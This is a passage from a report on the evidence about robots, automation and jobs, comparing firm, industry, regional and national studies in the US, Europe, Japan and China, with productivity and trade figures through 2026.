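| Bosone and colleagues | 20 European countries, 1995–2020 | Robots per 100 employees | No clear link on average |
| Mammadov | 32 European countries, 1994–2019 | Robots per 1,000 workers | Fewer in routine work |
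| Graetz and Michaels | 17 countries, 1993–2007 | Robots | No clear change |
| Adachi and colleagues | Japan, 1978–2017 | Robots, as their prices fell | More |

Trade could explain some of these differences. Aghion and colleagues argue that robots have reduced employment in the United States partly because American firms sell mostly at home and compete mostly with one another. European industries face more foreign competition, so they can grow by taking sales from foreign producers. The idea is plausible, but the European studies do not test it directly. Bosone and colleagues found that sectors where trade grew fastest lost jobs, but they did not examine whether robots had a better effect on employment in sectors that traded more.

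The stage of adoption may also matter, though it does not explain every case. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, points out that Japan adopted robots unusually early and made them domestically. Adachi and colleagues found job gains there over four decades as a whole, though the gains should have faded if only an industry's first robots created jobs. However, early gains may have outweighed later losses.

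Measurement probably explains more than either. Even counts of robots in the same country differ. According to Kawaguchi, who co-wrote the Japanese study, Japanese industry figures and those of the International Federation of Robotics cover slightly different sets of machines. The Japanese total starts from shipments to domestic buyers and assumes that every robot lasts 12 years. If robots last longer, the true number in use is higher.

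The results depend much more on how widely a study defines automation. Aghion and colleagues studied all industrial equipment and found employment gains. The two French studies described earlier that looked only at robots found losses. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, found them at firms more exposed to automation, and *Competing with Robots* found them across whole industries. As with the American tax break, gains from most equipment may hide losses from the small part that replaces workers.

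The definition cannot be the only reason, because Aghion and colleagues also found in an event study that employment rose at French firms that imported robots. An event study would give that result if firms imported robots when demand for their products was growing, as Bonfiglioli and colleagues found. Half of France's robot imports by value went to the car industry, so the evidence on French robots depends heavily on how car makers and their suppliers fared in those years.

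## Robots and employment in local labour markets

When a factory cuts its workforce, nearby shops and builders lose customers. The industry's employment figures don't include any jobs lost at those businesses, or jobs that robots bring to other local firms, such as the contractors who install and maintain the machines. Economists try to capture both effects by comparing places. Studies of the United States use commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work.

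### Estimating where the robots went

There are no public figures for the number of robots in each American town. The International Federation of Robotics counts them by country and industry, so researchers estimate each place's share from its earlier mix of industries, another use of the shift-share design.

Suppose car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers, plastics makers add 10 and other industries add none. In one zone, 10 per cent of workers are in car plants and 5 per cent in plastics. The zone's exposure to robots is 0.1 × 50 + 0.05 × 10, or 5.5 robots per thousand workers. A zone with 1 per cent in car plants and 5 per cent in plastics has an exposure of 1.

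In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated how robots affected employment in the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States. An American car maker might buy robots because its union had won higher wages, and those wages could also cost jobs. To separate the effect of robots from the effect of wages, they predicted American robot use from the growth of robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived.

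The method assigns robots to every town with a car plant, whether or not that plant bought any. The average for these towns therefore includes plants that lost customers to automated rivals. Studies of firms put those plants in the comparison group.

Regional comparisons miss any effect that reaches the whole country. Suppose 60 per cent of adults have jobs in both a car town and a farming town. Robots lower the rate in the car town to 59 per cent. Cars also become cheaper, so people everywhere have more money for other things, and the rate in the farming town rises to 60.5 per cent. Comparing the towns gives an estimated loss of 1.5 points, although the car town lost only 1. If twice as many people live in farming towns as in car towns, the country has lost no jobs.

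### American commuting zones, 1990–2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in a US commuting zone with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points, and hourly pay by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone that gained no robots. The United States as a whole added roughly one robot per thousand workers, or about 120,000 robots, between 1993 and 2007. The estimate implies that about six jobs were lost per robot.

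The loss of six local jobs per robot is large, since Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of three people. Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, where demand fell as factory workers lost their jobs or took lower pay. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had stopped looking for it, so unemployment figures would show only a small part of the job losses.

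Exposure to robots was about one robot per thousand workers higher in Pittsburgh than in Omaha, and about nine higher in Detroit than in West Palm Beach, Florida. At 0.39 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers, the second gap implies a 3.5-point difference in the employment rate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether these losses reflected a longer decline in old industrial towns. They found that the zones that later had the most exposure to robots had done no worse than others from 1970 to 1990. They also adjusted for Chinese imports, which they estimate reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

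### The local and the national estimate

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the national employment loss from robots is about half the local loss. They derived the national figure from the local one using a model of trade between commuting zones, in which cheaper goods and the profits from robots benefit people across the country.

| One more robot per thousand workers, US, 1990–2007 | Employment rate | Hourly pay | Jobs per robot |
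|---|---|---|---|
| Local effect, compared with other zones | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about −6 |
| National effect, from the model | −0.2 points | −0.42% | −3.3 |

The national loss is about 400,000 jobs. Some writers still quote the ranges in an earlier working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which were 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 per cent for pay.

The local effect is estimated from data, while the national effect also depends on the model's assumptions, including that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30 per cent and that buyers switch easily between similar goods from different zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that reasonable changes to the assumptions make little difference, but they advise more caution with the national figure. If other zones benefited much more than in the model, the national loss could disappear without any change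 in the local estimate.

### Whether the American losses lasted

The losses look smaller when the data run past 2007. Altindag, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance*, used much the same method on 557 commuting zones from 2004 to 2016 and found no loss of employment.

| Study | Period | Employment rate, per extra robot per thousand workers | Hourly pay |
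|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | −0.77% |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 2000–2007 | −0.59 points | −1.19% |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 1990–2014 | −0.25 points | −1.13% |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 2000–2014 | −0.34 points | −1.60% |
| Altindag and colleagues | 2004–2016 | +0.10 points | – |

The average zone in the later study gained 2.3 robots per thousand workers. If the 1990–2007 relationship had still held, that zone's employment rate would have fallen by about 0.9 percentage points relative to a zone that gained none. The estimate by Altindag and colleagues implies a relative rise of about 0.2 percentage points.

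Altindag and colleagues also split the 12 years into four periods. In the more exposed zones, each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall in the employment rate of 0.19 points in 2004–07, no clear change in 2007–10, and rises of 0.14 points in 2010–13 and 0.20 points in 2013–16. They conclude that robots displaced workers early on and that the effect turned positive as robots spread.

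Changes in the car industry may also explain the estimates. Car makers installed 81 per cent of the new industrial robots in the United States between 2004 and 2016, so the comparison is largely between car towns and other places. Employment in American vehicle assembly plants had fallen sharply by 2009 and then recovered, and the estimates follow the same path. Altindag and colleagues also used the same measure of exposure, covering all 12 years, in each of the four periods. The results therefore show how one set of towns did through a slump and a recovery, not the effect of the robots installed in each period.

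The size of the later gains also points to the car industry. In a separate estimate for 2010 to 2016, one more robot per thousand workers went with a rise of 0.69 percentage points in the employment rate, or roughly ten extra jobs per robot. It is hard to see how one robot could create so many. Altindag and colleagues checked whether the ups and downs of the car industry explained their main finding, on claims for disability benefits, and the finding held, but those checks do not cover employment.

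In Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier study, the share of people working in the car industry explains 67 per cent of the differences in exposure to robots between zones. But when they separated car makers' robots from all others, the effects on employment were similar, at −0.46 and −0.37 points. The early job losses therefore do not depend on the car industry alone.

Lower pay may also have helped to bring jobs back. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their data from 2007 to 2014, job losses shrank but wage losses grew. They suggest that wages kept adjusting in the affected zones and reversed some of the job losses. If so, those jobs returned because labour had become cheaper rather than because robots had created work. Altindag and colleagues do not report wages, so their results cannot be used to test this.

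The early American result is good evidence for 1990 to 2007 but a poor basis for predicting the effects of later robots. The evidence that later robots added jobs is weak.

### Germany: fewer factory jobs and more service jobs

German factories use many more robots than American ones. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014, when the average region's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers. The most exposed regions were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. The paper found almost no effect on total employment, because job losses in factories and gains elsewhere were about equal.

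| Jobs per extra robot | Manufacturing | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 | about −2 | about −4 | about −6 |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.3 |

The American split between factory and other jobs is a rough calculation from Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that manufacturing accounted for about a third of the fall in employment. It suggests that each robot eliminated about two factory jobs in both countries and that the big difference was outside the factories. Dauth and colleagues describe the German displacement as about half the size of the American. That matches a comparison of 1.7 with the American national figure of 3.3, but the 3.3 covers all kinds of work, not only factory jobs.

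Dauth and colleagues measure the uncertainty of their German estimates in two ways. Under the more cautious method, neither the loss of factory jobs nor the gain in service jobs is clearly different from zero. For total employment, the margin of error runs from a loss of about four jobs per robot to a gain of four or five, which rules out a loss as large as the American one but not a smaller loss.

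Nearly nine-tenths of the gain outside manufacturing was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained very little. Dauth and colleagues think firms with robots bought more services from other local firms. They also raise the possibility that automation sped up outsourcing. If a car maker dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, factory jobs become service jobs without adding work to the region. Outsourcing could account for some of the apparent offset.

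### Who lost out in Germany

People who already worked in manufacturing were more likely to stay at their original plant if their region was more exposed to robots. About three-quarters of this extra job security came from people who moved to a different occupation in the same plant, often one with better pay and less routine work. But those who left their plant found it harder to get another manufacturing job nearby.

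Slightly more than half of the net fall in manufacturing employment consisted of jobs that young people entering the labour market did not get. They went into services instead, where new entrants gained more jobs than they lost in manufacturing. In the more exposed regions, a larger share of people under 30 had degrees and a smaller share had completed apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues therefore think young people may not have been worse off in the end, though the study does not establish this.

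In data that followed individual manufacturing workers, average earnings barely changed. People who stayed at their plant earned more, and those who had to leave it earned less. An average regional effect close to zero can therefore include large losses for some workers.

Employment in the United States followed a similar pattern by age. Between 2004 and 2016, employment in zones exposed to robots rose most among 55- to 64-year-olds and did not rise among people under 35. Applications for disability benefits fell most among the older group. Robots may have taken over heavy work that would otherwise have forced older workers out, although a recovery in the car industry would also have kept more of them employed.

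### Institutions and exports

German firms' treatment of their existing staff may explain part of the difference in services. Robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, so factory workers kept their wages and went on spending them locally. In the United States, job losses and lower pay in factories spread to shops and builders.

Dauth and colleagues tested the role of institutions by comparing German regions with high and low trade union membership. In regions with high membership, the effect of robots on keeping workers at their plant was twice as large as in regions with low membership, and the loss of manufacturing employment was about a third as large. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance as the reason for the difference in total losses. Regions with strong unions may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of factory they have.

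Exports may also explain why the German and American results differ. In Germany, the job gains outside manufacturing came from regions exposed to robots in the car industry, while the factory job losses were similar whichever industry used the robots. Germany exports many of its cars, so lower costs can bring in orders from abroad as well as from German buyers, and this extra business helps a car region offset the jobs lost to robots. American car towns benefited less if their plants competed mainly for American customers.

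China is a difficult case for the idea that exports protected German workers from robots, because it exports even more than Germany. Giuntella, Lu and Wang followed Chinese households through surveys in the 2010s and compared people in places with more and less exposure to robots. More exposed workers were less likely to have a job and earned less per hour, and the losses were concentrated among people with little education. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure cut employment by about 7.5 per cent, but people who kept their jobs worked about 14 per cent more hours, so total hours did not fall. China has no independent trade unions, which fits the idea that German institutions limited the harm to workers, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a reliable test.

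### Robots or all machinery

French evidence seems to contradict the American findings. In an event study of French commuting zones, Jaravel and colleagues found that employment and wages rose in zones that invested more in modern manufacturing equipment, including automation. As in other event studies, the rise could reflect growth that the machines did not cause. But the result agrees with the French industry studies, in which Aghion and colleagues found job gains where firms competed with imports.

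Local pay rose, whereas the French studies of firms and industries found no clear change in hourly pay. Competition for workers may explain the difference. If a growing factory pushes up pay at every employer in town, the increase shows up in a comparison between towns but not in one between firms in the same town.

The French results probably differ from the American ones mainly because the French researchers counted all modern equipment, not just robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo separated the two in their American data. Employment and wages tended to rise in zones where industries were adding a lot of capital of all kinds, although not every version of the estimate was clearly different from zero, while the effect of robots was still negative. As with the American tax break, the effect of machinery in general is a poor guide to the effect of machines that replace workers.

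### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines estimates from many studies and checks whether researchers and journals have favoured striking results. If small, imprecise studies report larger job losses than large, precise ones, the likely reason is that small studies with unremarkable results were never published.

Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024) pooled more than 600 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies. They found signs of a bias towards publishing negative estimates, and after correcting for it they put the average effect close to zero. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider pooled estimates of the effect on wages and also found an average close to zero.

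These results are good evidence against the view that robots have destroyed jobs wherever they have spread. They are less useful for predicting what robots will do in a particular place, because the average combines estimates for firms, industries and regions, which measure different things. Averaging a loss of six jobs per robot in American commuting zones with a small gain in German regions gives a number that describes neither country. The studies are also not independent, because many use the same robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics. Much of the variation in those counts comes from the car industry, so a slump in car making could push many of the estimates in the same direction.

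## Output, productivity and jobs in whole economies

National totals include effects that comparisons between regions miss, such as a nationwide fall in prices. Customers and jobs that move between firms or towns cancel out in these totals. However, nobody can compare a country that automated with an identical one that did not.

The equation that links a plant's output to its workforce also applies to a whole economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US nonfarm businesses raised output by 2.7 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose by 2.3 per cent a year and hours worked by 0.4 per cent. Over the whole period of almost seven years, output grew by about 20 per cent and hours worked by less than 3 per cent.

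Without productivity growth, the same output would have needed a fifth more work, and the country did not have enough people to do it. The growth therefore did not deprive the country of 17 per cent of its working hours. Because a country has a limited number of workers, higher demand for labour may mostly raise pay, so many national studies measure the total wage bill as well as the number of jobs.

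### Measuring automation through the wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the wage bill to estimate how much automation and new tasks have affected American workers since the Second World War. No statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over, so they worked it out from what else changed:

1. They took growth in GDP per head as the productivity effect, because the wage bill would grow at this rate if labour's share of income stayed the same.
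2. They added the effect of activity moving between industries with high and low labour shares.
3. They estimated how far each industry's labour share should have moved because wages and the cost of machines had changed.
4. They attributed whatever change in the labour share remained to tasks moving between people and machines.

Suppose labour's share of an industry's value added falls from 60 to 57 per cent, a fall of 5 per cent, while labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to machines, after allowing for improvements in both. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, at which firms replace too few workers to offset the higher cost of labour. The labour share should therefore have risen by 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.4 × 10), so the unexplained change is −5.8 per cent.

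They count a negative unexplained change over a five-year window as displacement by automation, and a positive one as reinstatement through new tasks. They did this for 43 industries up to 1987 and 61 afterwards.

| Effect on the US wage bill per head, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
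| Total growth, including small other effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the United States between 1947 and 1987, the displacement of workers from tasks by automation was offset by reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for workers, and the wage bill grew in step with the economy. After 1987 displacement was stronger and reinstatement weaker, which together reduced the demand for labour by about 10 per cent over 30 years. In manufacturing, displacement reduced it by about 30 per cent. The wage bill per head has hardly grown since 2000.

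The wage bill grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly after 1987 than before. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise faster displacement, but in their own figures slower productivity growth accounts for nearly 0.9 points of the slowdown and the shift in tasks for just over 0.3. They suspect that the two are linked, because inventing fewer new tasks holds back productivity and firms that automate too eagerly end up with so-so machines that save little. They do not test this explanation for the productivity slowdown in their accounts.

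### Objections to reading technology off the labour share

The method assumes competitive markets, and Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that changes in market power would distort it. Suppose an industry pays $60 million in wages and $40 million for its machines. Some of its firms then merge and raise prices, which lifts value added to $105 million. Labour's share falls from 60 to 57.1 per cent, and the method records a displacement of nearly 5 per cent, although everybody still does the same tasks. Weaker competition among employers for staff would have the same effect.

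An industry's labour share can also fall because its mix of firms changes, even if no firm changes how it works. Autor, Dorn, Katz, Patterson and Van Reenen argued in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that sales have shifted towards large, very productive firms, which pay out less of their value added in wages. These firms may have grown because of their software, in which case technology still contributed to the fall, but not by taking over their workers' tasks.

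Offshoring is harder to tell apart from automation because both take tasks away from American factory workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries that moved more work abroad had larger unexplained falls. Accounting for offshoring did not weaken the link with automation, because the two had affected different industries.

Some direct evidence supports treating changes in the unexplained part of the labour share as effects of automation and new tasks. Industries with more robots, more routine jobs in 1990 or more computer-controlled equipment had larger falls in this part. Industries with more new job titles, or more newly important tasks within existing jobs, had larger rises. But this evidence covers only 1987 to 2017. The claim that automation was already rapid after the Second World War, and that new tasks made up for it, is based only on the unexplained part.

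The method may also underestimate both displacement and reinstatement, because it measures the balance between them better than the size of either. If automation cuts an industry's labour share by 5 per cent and new tasks raise it by 4 per cent in the same five years, the method records 1 per cent of displacement and no reinstatement.

The balance between higher output and fewer workers per unit seems to have worsened for workers since 2017. Labour's share of US nonfarm business output was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Either automation or higher profit margins could have lowered the share.

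### Losses in one industry, gains in others

Autor and Salomons followed the effects of technology from the industry where it arrives to the rest of the economy, using data on 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technology by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs. An industry's own employment goes into that calculation, so a hiring boom could distort it. To avoid this, they used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries.

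They then estimated four effects on employment. Wholesale trade, one of the industries with the largest effects on others, is an example. When wholesalers become more productive, they need fewer workers. Their customers, such as shops and restaurants, get cheaper supplies and can expand. The wholesalers' suppliers may sell them more or less. And because the country as a whole produces more, people have more to spend on everything.

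| Where employment changes | Per year | Over 37 years |
|---|---|---|
| The industry that became more productive | −0.22% | −8% |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35% | +13% |
| Industries that supply it | +0.05% | +2% |
| All industries, through higher national income | +0.30% | +11% |
| Total | +0.48% | +18% |

The gains elsewhere are more than three times as large as the loss within each industry. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend job losses in the most automated industries to a whole country.

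The income effect, the last of the four, is the least certain. It rests on the finding that when the rest of a country's economy grew by 1 per cent, employment in an industry grew by about 0.6 per cent. Population growth and immigration raise both output and employment, with or without new technology, and Autor and Salomons concluded in 2017 that population growth was the main reason employment had risen. But even if the income effect were zero, the other three would add up to a gain of 0.18 per cent a year.

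Total factor productivity is an imprecise measure of automation because it covers every kind of improvement, including better fertiliser and logistics. Autor and Salomons say they cannot separate automation from other improvements or tell whether robots have worse effects than earlier machines did.

Productivity growth lowered the labour share in the industries where it occurred, and other industries did not make up the loss as they did for jobs. Autor and Salomons estimate a total fall of 0.27 per cent a year, which would lower a labour share of 67 per cent by about 6 percentage points over the period.

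Their model fits some decades badly. It predicts a falling labour share in the 1970s, when the actual share rose by 0.51 per cent a year. In the 2000s it predicts a fall of 0.23 per cent a year, but the actual fall was 0.86 per cent. Either technology became less favourable to labour after 2000, as Acemoglu and Restrepo think, or something else was pushing the share down. The model does not show which explanation is right.

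### European jobs replaced and created

Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2019), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, studied a narrower kind of technology that is closer to automation, namely computers and other equipment that take over routine work. Routine work follows set rules that a programmer can write down. The data cover 238 regions in 27 European countries from 1999 to 2010.

By their measure, office clerks do the most routine work and professionals the least. In industries that sell beyond their own region, such as manufacturing and business services, employment in an occupation fell by 1.7 per cent a year relative to other occupations for each standard deviation by which its work was more routine. Employment of clerks therefore fell by about 5 per cent a year relative to that of professionals. From this they inferred that the cost of equipment for routine work was falling by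 nearly 8 per cent a year relative to other equipment, and they used a model to calculate three effects on jobs.

| Millions of jobs, 27 European countries, 1999–2010 | Workers that employers wanted at unchanged pay | People actually in work |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that machines replaced | −4.6 | −1.6 |
| Jobs from cheaper products | +4.0 | +1.4 |
| Jobs from local spending | +5.6 | +2.0 |
| Net change | +5.0 | +1.8 |

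The two columns differ because pay adjusts, which makes both the losses and the gains smaller. Gregory and colleagues assumed that a 1 per cent rise in pay brings 0.5 per cent more people into work.

The first two rows fit the simple theory of demand closely. Gregory and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent cut in the price of a region's products raises sales by 0.86 per cent. Cheaper products brought back 86 per cent of the jobs that machines had replaced, so the industries that used the machines lost a few jobs overall. If sales had risen by more than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in price, those industries would have gained jobs.

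All of the net gain came from local spending, shown in the third row. When a region sells more, its firms and workers earn more and spend part of the extra income at local restaurants, hairdressers and builders. For each job that cheaper products created, this spending created about 1.4 more, close to the 1.6 that the economist Enrico Moretti found for American cities.

The third row also depends most on assumptions, because it involves the old dispute about what owners do with the savings from machinery. Gregory and colleagues assume that people spend the profits from new technology in the region where it is used. When they counted only wages, the gain in the first column halved from 5 million jobs to 2.5 million. If the shareholders of a Polish factory live in Munich, some of the new restaurant jobs will be in Munich, and if they save the money, there may be none.

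The model also attributes the whole relative decline of routine occupations to machines, although some European firms moved routine work to other countries in those years. Offshoring would have reduced the share of clerks and assembly workers in the data in the same way. If it explains part of the decline, the estimates of both jobs lost to machines and jobs gained from cheaper products are too high.

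The net change has a margin of error of 0.4 million to 3 million people in work. Total employment in these countries grew by 23 million, so routine-replacing technology accounts for about a twelfth of the growth. The journal version, *Racing With or Against the Machine?* (Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage, 2021), reaches the same conclusion, with the same caveat that it depends on who receives the gains.

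### The first year or two

New technology may reduce employment at first and raise it later. The studies above cannot show this because Autor and Salomons add together the effects over six years and the European model describes only where the economy ends up. Economists who study booms and recessions have disagreed about the timing for more than 25 years.

Jordi Galí started the argument with *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999), which found that total hours worked in the US fell after technological improvements. Using data from 1948 to 1994, he separated the productivity changes caused by technology from the rest by assuming that only technology can change output per hour permanently. On this assumption, a boom or an interest rate cut may raise output per hour only temporarily.

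His explanation was that firms do not change their prices every day. If a firm's workers become 2 per cent more productive and its price stays the same, it sells about as much as before and needs 2 per cent fewer hours. Sales catch up only when prices come down.

Basu, Fernald and Kimball found a similar result with a different method in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2006). They measured US technology directly for 1949 to 1996, after removing changes that came from people and machines working harder in good times. In the year technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply and output barely moved. Over the next several years, hours and investment returned to normal and output rose strongly.

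Jonas Fisher's *The Dynamic Effects of Neutral and Investment-Specific Technology Shocks* (2006) used US data from 1955 to 2000 to separate technology that makes capital goods cheaper from technology that makes everything cheaper. It identified the first kind by lasting falls in the price of equipment relative to other goods. When equipment became cheaper, hours worked rose, and this kind of technology accounted for most of technology's effect on fluctuations in employment.

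These results conflict less than they seem to. Cheaper equipment gives firms a reason to buy now, and building, delivering and installing it takes labour. A better way of organising a warehouse needs no such spending, so its first effect is to save labour. Automation has both effects, since making and installing a robot takes work before the robot saves any.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat the data on hours. Galí used the change in hours from quarter to quarter. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson used the level of hours per person instead and found that hours rose after an improvement in technology. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since hours per person drift for decades at a time for reasons such as women entering paid work, and researchers can mistake this drift for an effect of technology.

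The answer may also differ between periods. Autor and Salomons cite work by Michelle Alexopoulos and Jon Cohen, who found that new technology raised productivity and lowered unemployment in the United States between 1909 and 1949. Electrification and the spread of the car required a lot of construction. The evidence for a dip in hours is strongest for the decades after the Second World War, and even then the dip lasted only a few years.

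### Factories in the United States and China

In manufacturing, where most robots are used, the American figures are very different from those for the whole economy. Between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, factory output grew by 0.1 per cent a year, hours worked fell by 0.2 per cent a year and output per hour rose by 0.3 per cent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

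The figures below differ in coverage between the two countries. The Chinese worker counts include mining, utilities and construction as well as factories. The output and equipment figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics' annual report for 2024.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | +0.1% a year, end of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | +6.1% in 2024, larger manufacturers |
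| Work | Factory hours −0.2% a year, same period | About 232 million workers in 2012, 215 million in 2023 |
| Equipment | 38,400 robots installed in 2025, up 12% | 354,000 robots installed in 2025, up 20%; spending on equipment across the economy up 15.7% in 2024 |

The American robot count comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026) and the Chinese one from EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Robot Installations Rose 12% in 2025; China’s Rose 20%* (2026).

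Industrial work has shrunk in both China and the United States, for different reasons. In China, output grew fast, but output per worker grew faster. In the United States, neither output nor output per hour grew much, and slow sales explain more of the decline in work than automation does. If American factory output had grown as fast as nonfarm business output since 2019, with the same small gains in productivity, factories would have needed about 17 per cent more hours of work.

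The calculation leaves out any customers that American factories might have kept from foreign rivals if they had automated more.

Figures for a single quarter are a poor guide to any of this because they can be heavily revised. The official estimate in November 2026, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), showed manufacturing productivity rising at an annual rate of 0.3 per cent in the third quarter. A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised this to a fall of 0.5 per cent and raised the figure for all nonfarm business from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent.

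### Productivity, weak demand or trade

Most of the loss of American factory jobs happened in the decade after 2000. In a widely quoted paper, *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015), Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University attributed about 88 per cent of the loss to productivity growth and about 13 per cent to trade. They calculated that factories would have needed 20.9 million workers to make their 2010 output at 2000 productivity, compared with the 12.1 million they employed.

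This calculation uses the equation for employment to assign causes, which the equation cannot do. It assumes that factories would have sold just as much in 2010 if each unit had taken 73 per cent more labour, but at that cost many of their customers would have gone to foreign suppliers.

Susan Houseman raised a different objection, to the productivity figures themselves, in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018). Computers and electronics make up only about an eighth of American manufacturing but account for most of its measured growth. Statisticians adjust output for quality, so if a chip becomes twice as fast but sells for the same price, they record twice as much output.

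Suppose chip makers account for an eighth of manufacturing and their measured output grows by 20 per cent a year because chips improve, while the rest of the sector grows by 0.5 per cent. Manufacturing as a whole then grows by nearly 3 per cent. It seems to be thriving with ever fewer workers, although seven-eighths of it is almost stagnant and the chip makers may employ as many people as before to make the same number of chips. Houseman concluded that the data did not justify blaming automation for most of the job losses after 2000, and that trade mattered much more than was usually claimed.

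Robert Lawrence and Lawrence Edwards had already made the main argument against blaming trade deficits for the decline in manufacturing jobs. Manufacturing's share of employment has fallen for half a century in almost every rich country, including Germany and others that export far more than they import, so trade deficits cannot explain a decline this widespread. Lawrence and Edwards argue that productivity grew faster in factories than in the rest of the economy, while people did not buy enough extra goods to make up for it. Bessen found the same saturation of demand in cotton, steel and cars.

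The two positions are partly about different things, since Lawrence and Edwards explain a slow decline in factories' share of jobs over many decades, while Houseman explains a sudden fall in the number of factory jobs. American factory employment stayed around 17 million through the 1990s and then fell by about a third in ten years. Productivity growth did not jump in 2000, so it is a weak explanation for the timing of the fall.

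Chinese imports fit the timing of the job losses better. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price compared industries that faced more and less competition from China between 1999 and 2011. They estimated that Chinese imports directly eliminated about 560,000 of the 5.8 million factory jobs lost, or 10 per cent. Including factory jobs lost because American suppliers lost orders, the figure was nearly a million, or 17 per cent. They put the loss across the whole economy, including shops and services near the factories, at between 2 and 2.4 million jobs.

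Some later estimates are larger. FREE Policy Briefs put the losses at up to 2.2 million direct jobs and up to 3 million including knock-on effects. The direct figure seems to include some losses that the original study attributed to suppliers and local spending. In other countries, the effect depended on what they sold. Dorn and Levell (2024) report in *Trade and inequality in Europe and the US* that Chinese competition reduced employment and earnings for exposed workers in several European countries as well as in the United States. Germany suffered less, partly because China was buying its machines.

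If Chinese imports explain 10 to 17 per cent of the job losses, the rest includes jobs lost to rising productivity, imports from other countries, American companies moving factories abroad, and the recession of 2008 and 2009, which cut sales of cars and building materials. Nobody has convincingly separated these causes, because they affect one another. A firm that faces Chinese competition may automate to survive or close its least productive plant, and either response raises the industry's output per worker.

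The productivity explanation is much weaker for the years since then. Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 0.1 per cent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019 and by 0.3 per cent a year afterwards, a total of about 3 per cent in almost 19 years. Gains that small could have removed very few jobs, even if they had not increased sales.

### Robots and workers in 2025

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that American factories had added more robots than workers in 2025. According to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, factories installed about 38,500 industrial robots and cut more than 100,000 jobs. The robot figure is close to the federation's count of 38,400.

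The comparison sets gross robot installations against the net change in jobs, which is hires minus departures. If a third of the new robots replaced old ones, as seems to happen worldwide, American factories added only about 26,000 robots. ПРАЙМ's headline goes further and wrongly puts robot installations above hiring. American manufacturers hire roughly 300,000 people a month, so in 2025 they hired far more people than they installed robots, though slightly more people left than were hired.

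The number of robots installed does not reliably explain the job losses. If each robot does the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, 38,400 robots could do the work of 115,000 people, which is close to the number of jobs lost. But American factories also installed about 34,000 robots in 2024, so by the same arithmetic they would have lost about 100,000 jobs that year, and would lose as many in every similar year, whatever happened to sales. The arithmetic also leaves out any extra output from the robots.

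According to ПРАЙМ, Bloomberg's explanation was that manufacturers want to produce more at home and are short of workers. A shortage of workers seems inconsistent with a loss of 100,000 jobs, although some plants may be unable to fill vacancies while others close.

Companies in North America, mostly in the United States, ordered a quarter more industrial robots in the latest quarter than a year earlier, according to ПРАЙМ's *Компании Северной Америки заказали на четверть больше промышленных роботов* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Hours worked in American factories rose at an annual rate of 1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Many of the robots on order were not yet at work, so the rise in hours is weak evidence of their effect on jobs.

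## Investment in artificial intelligence

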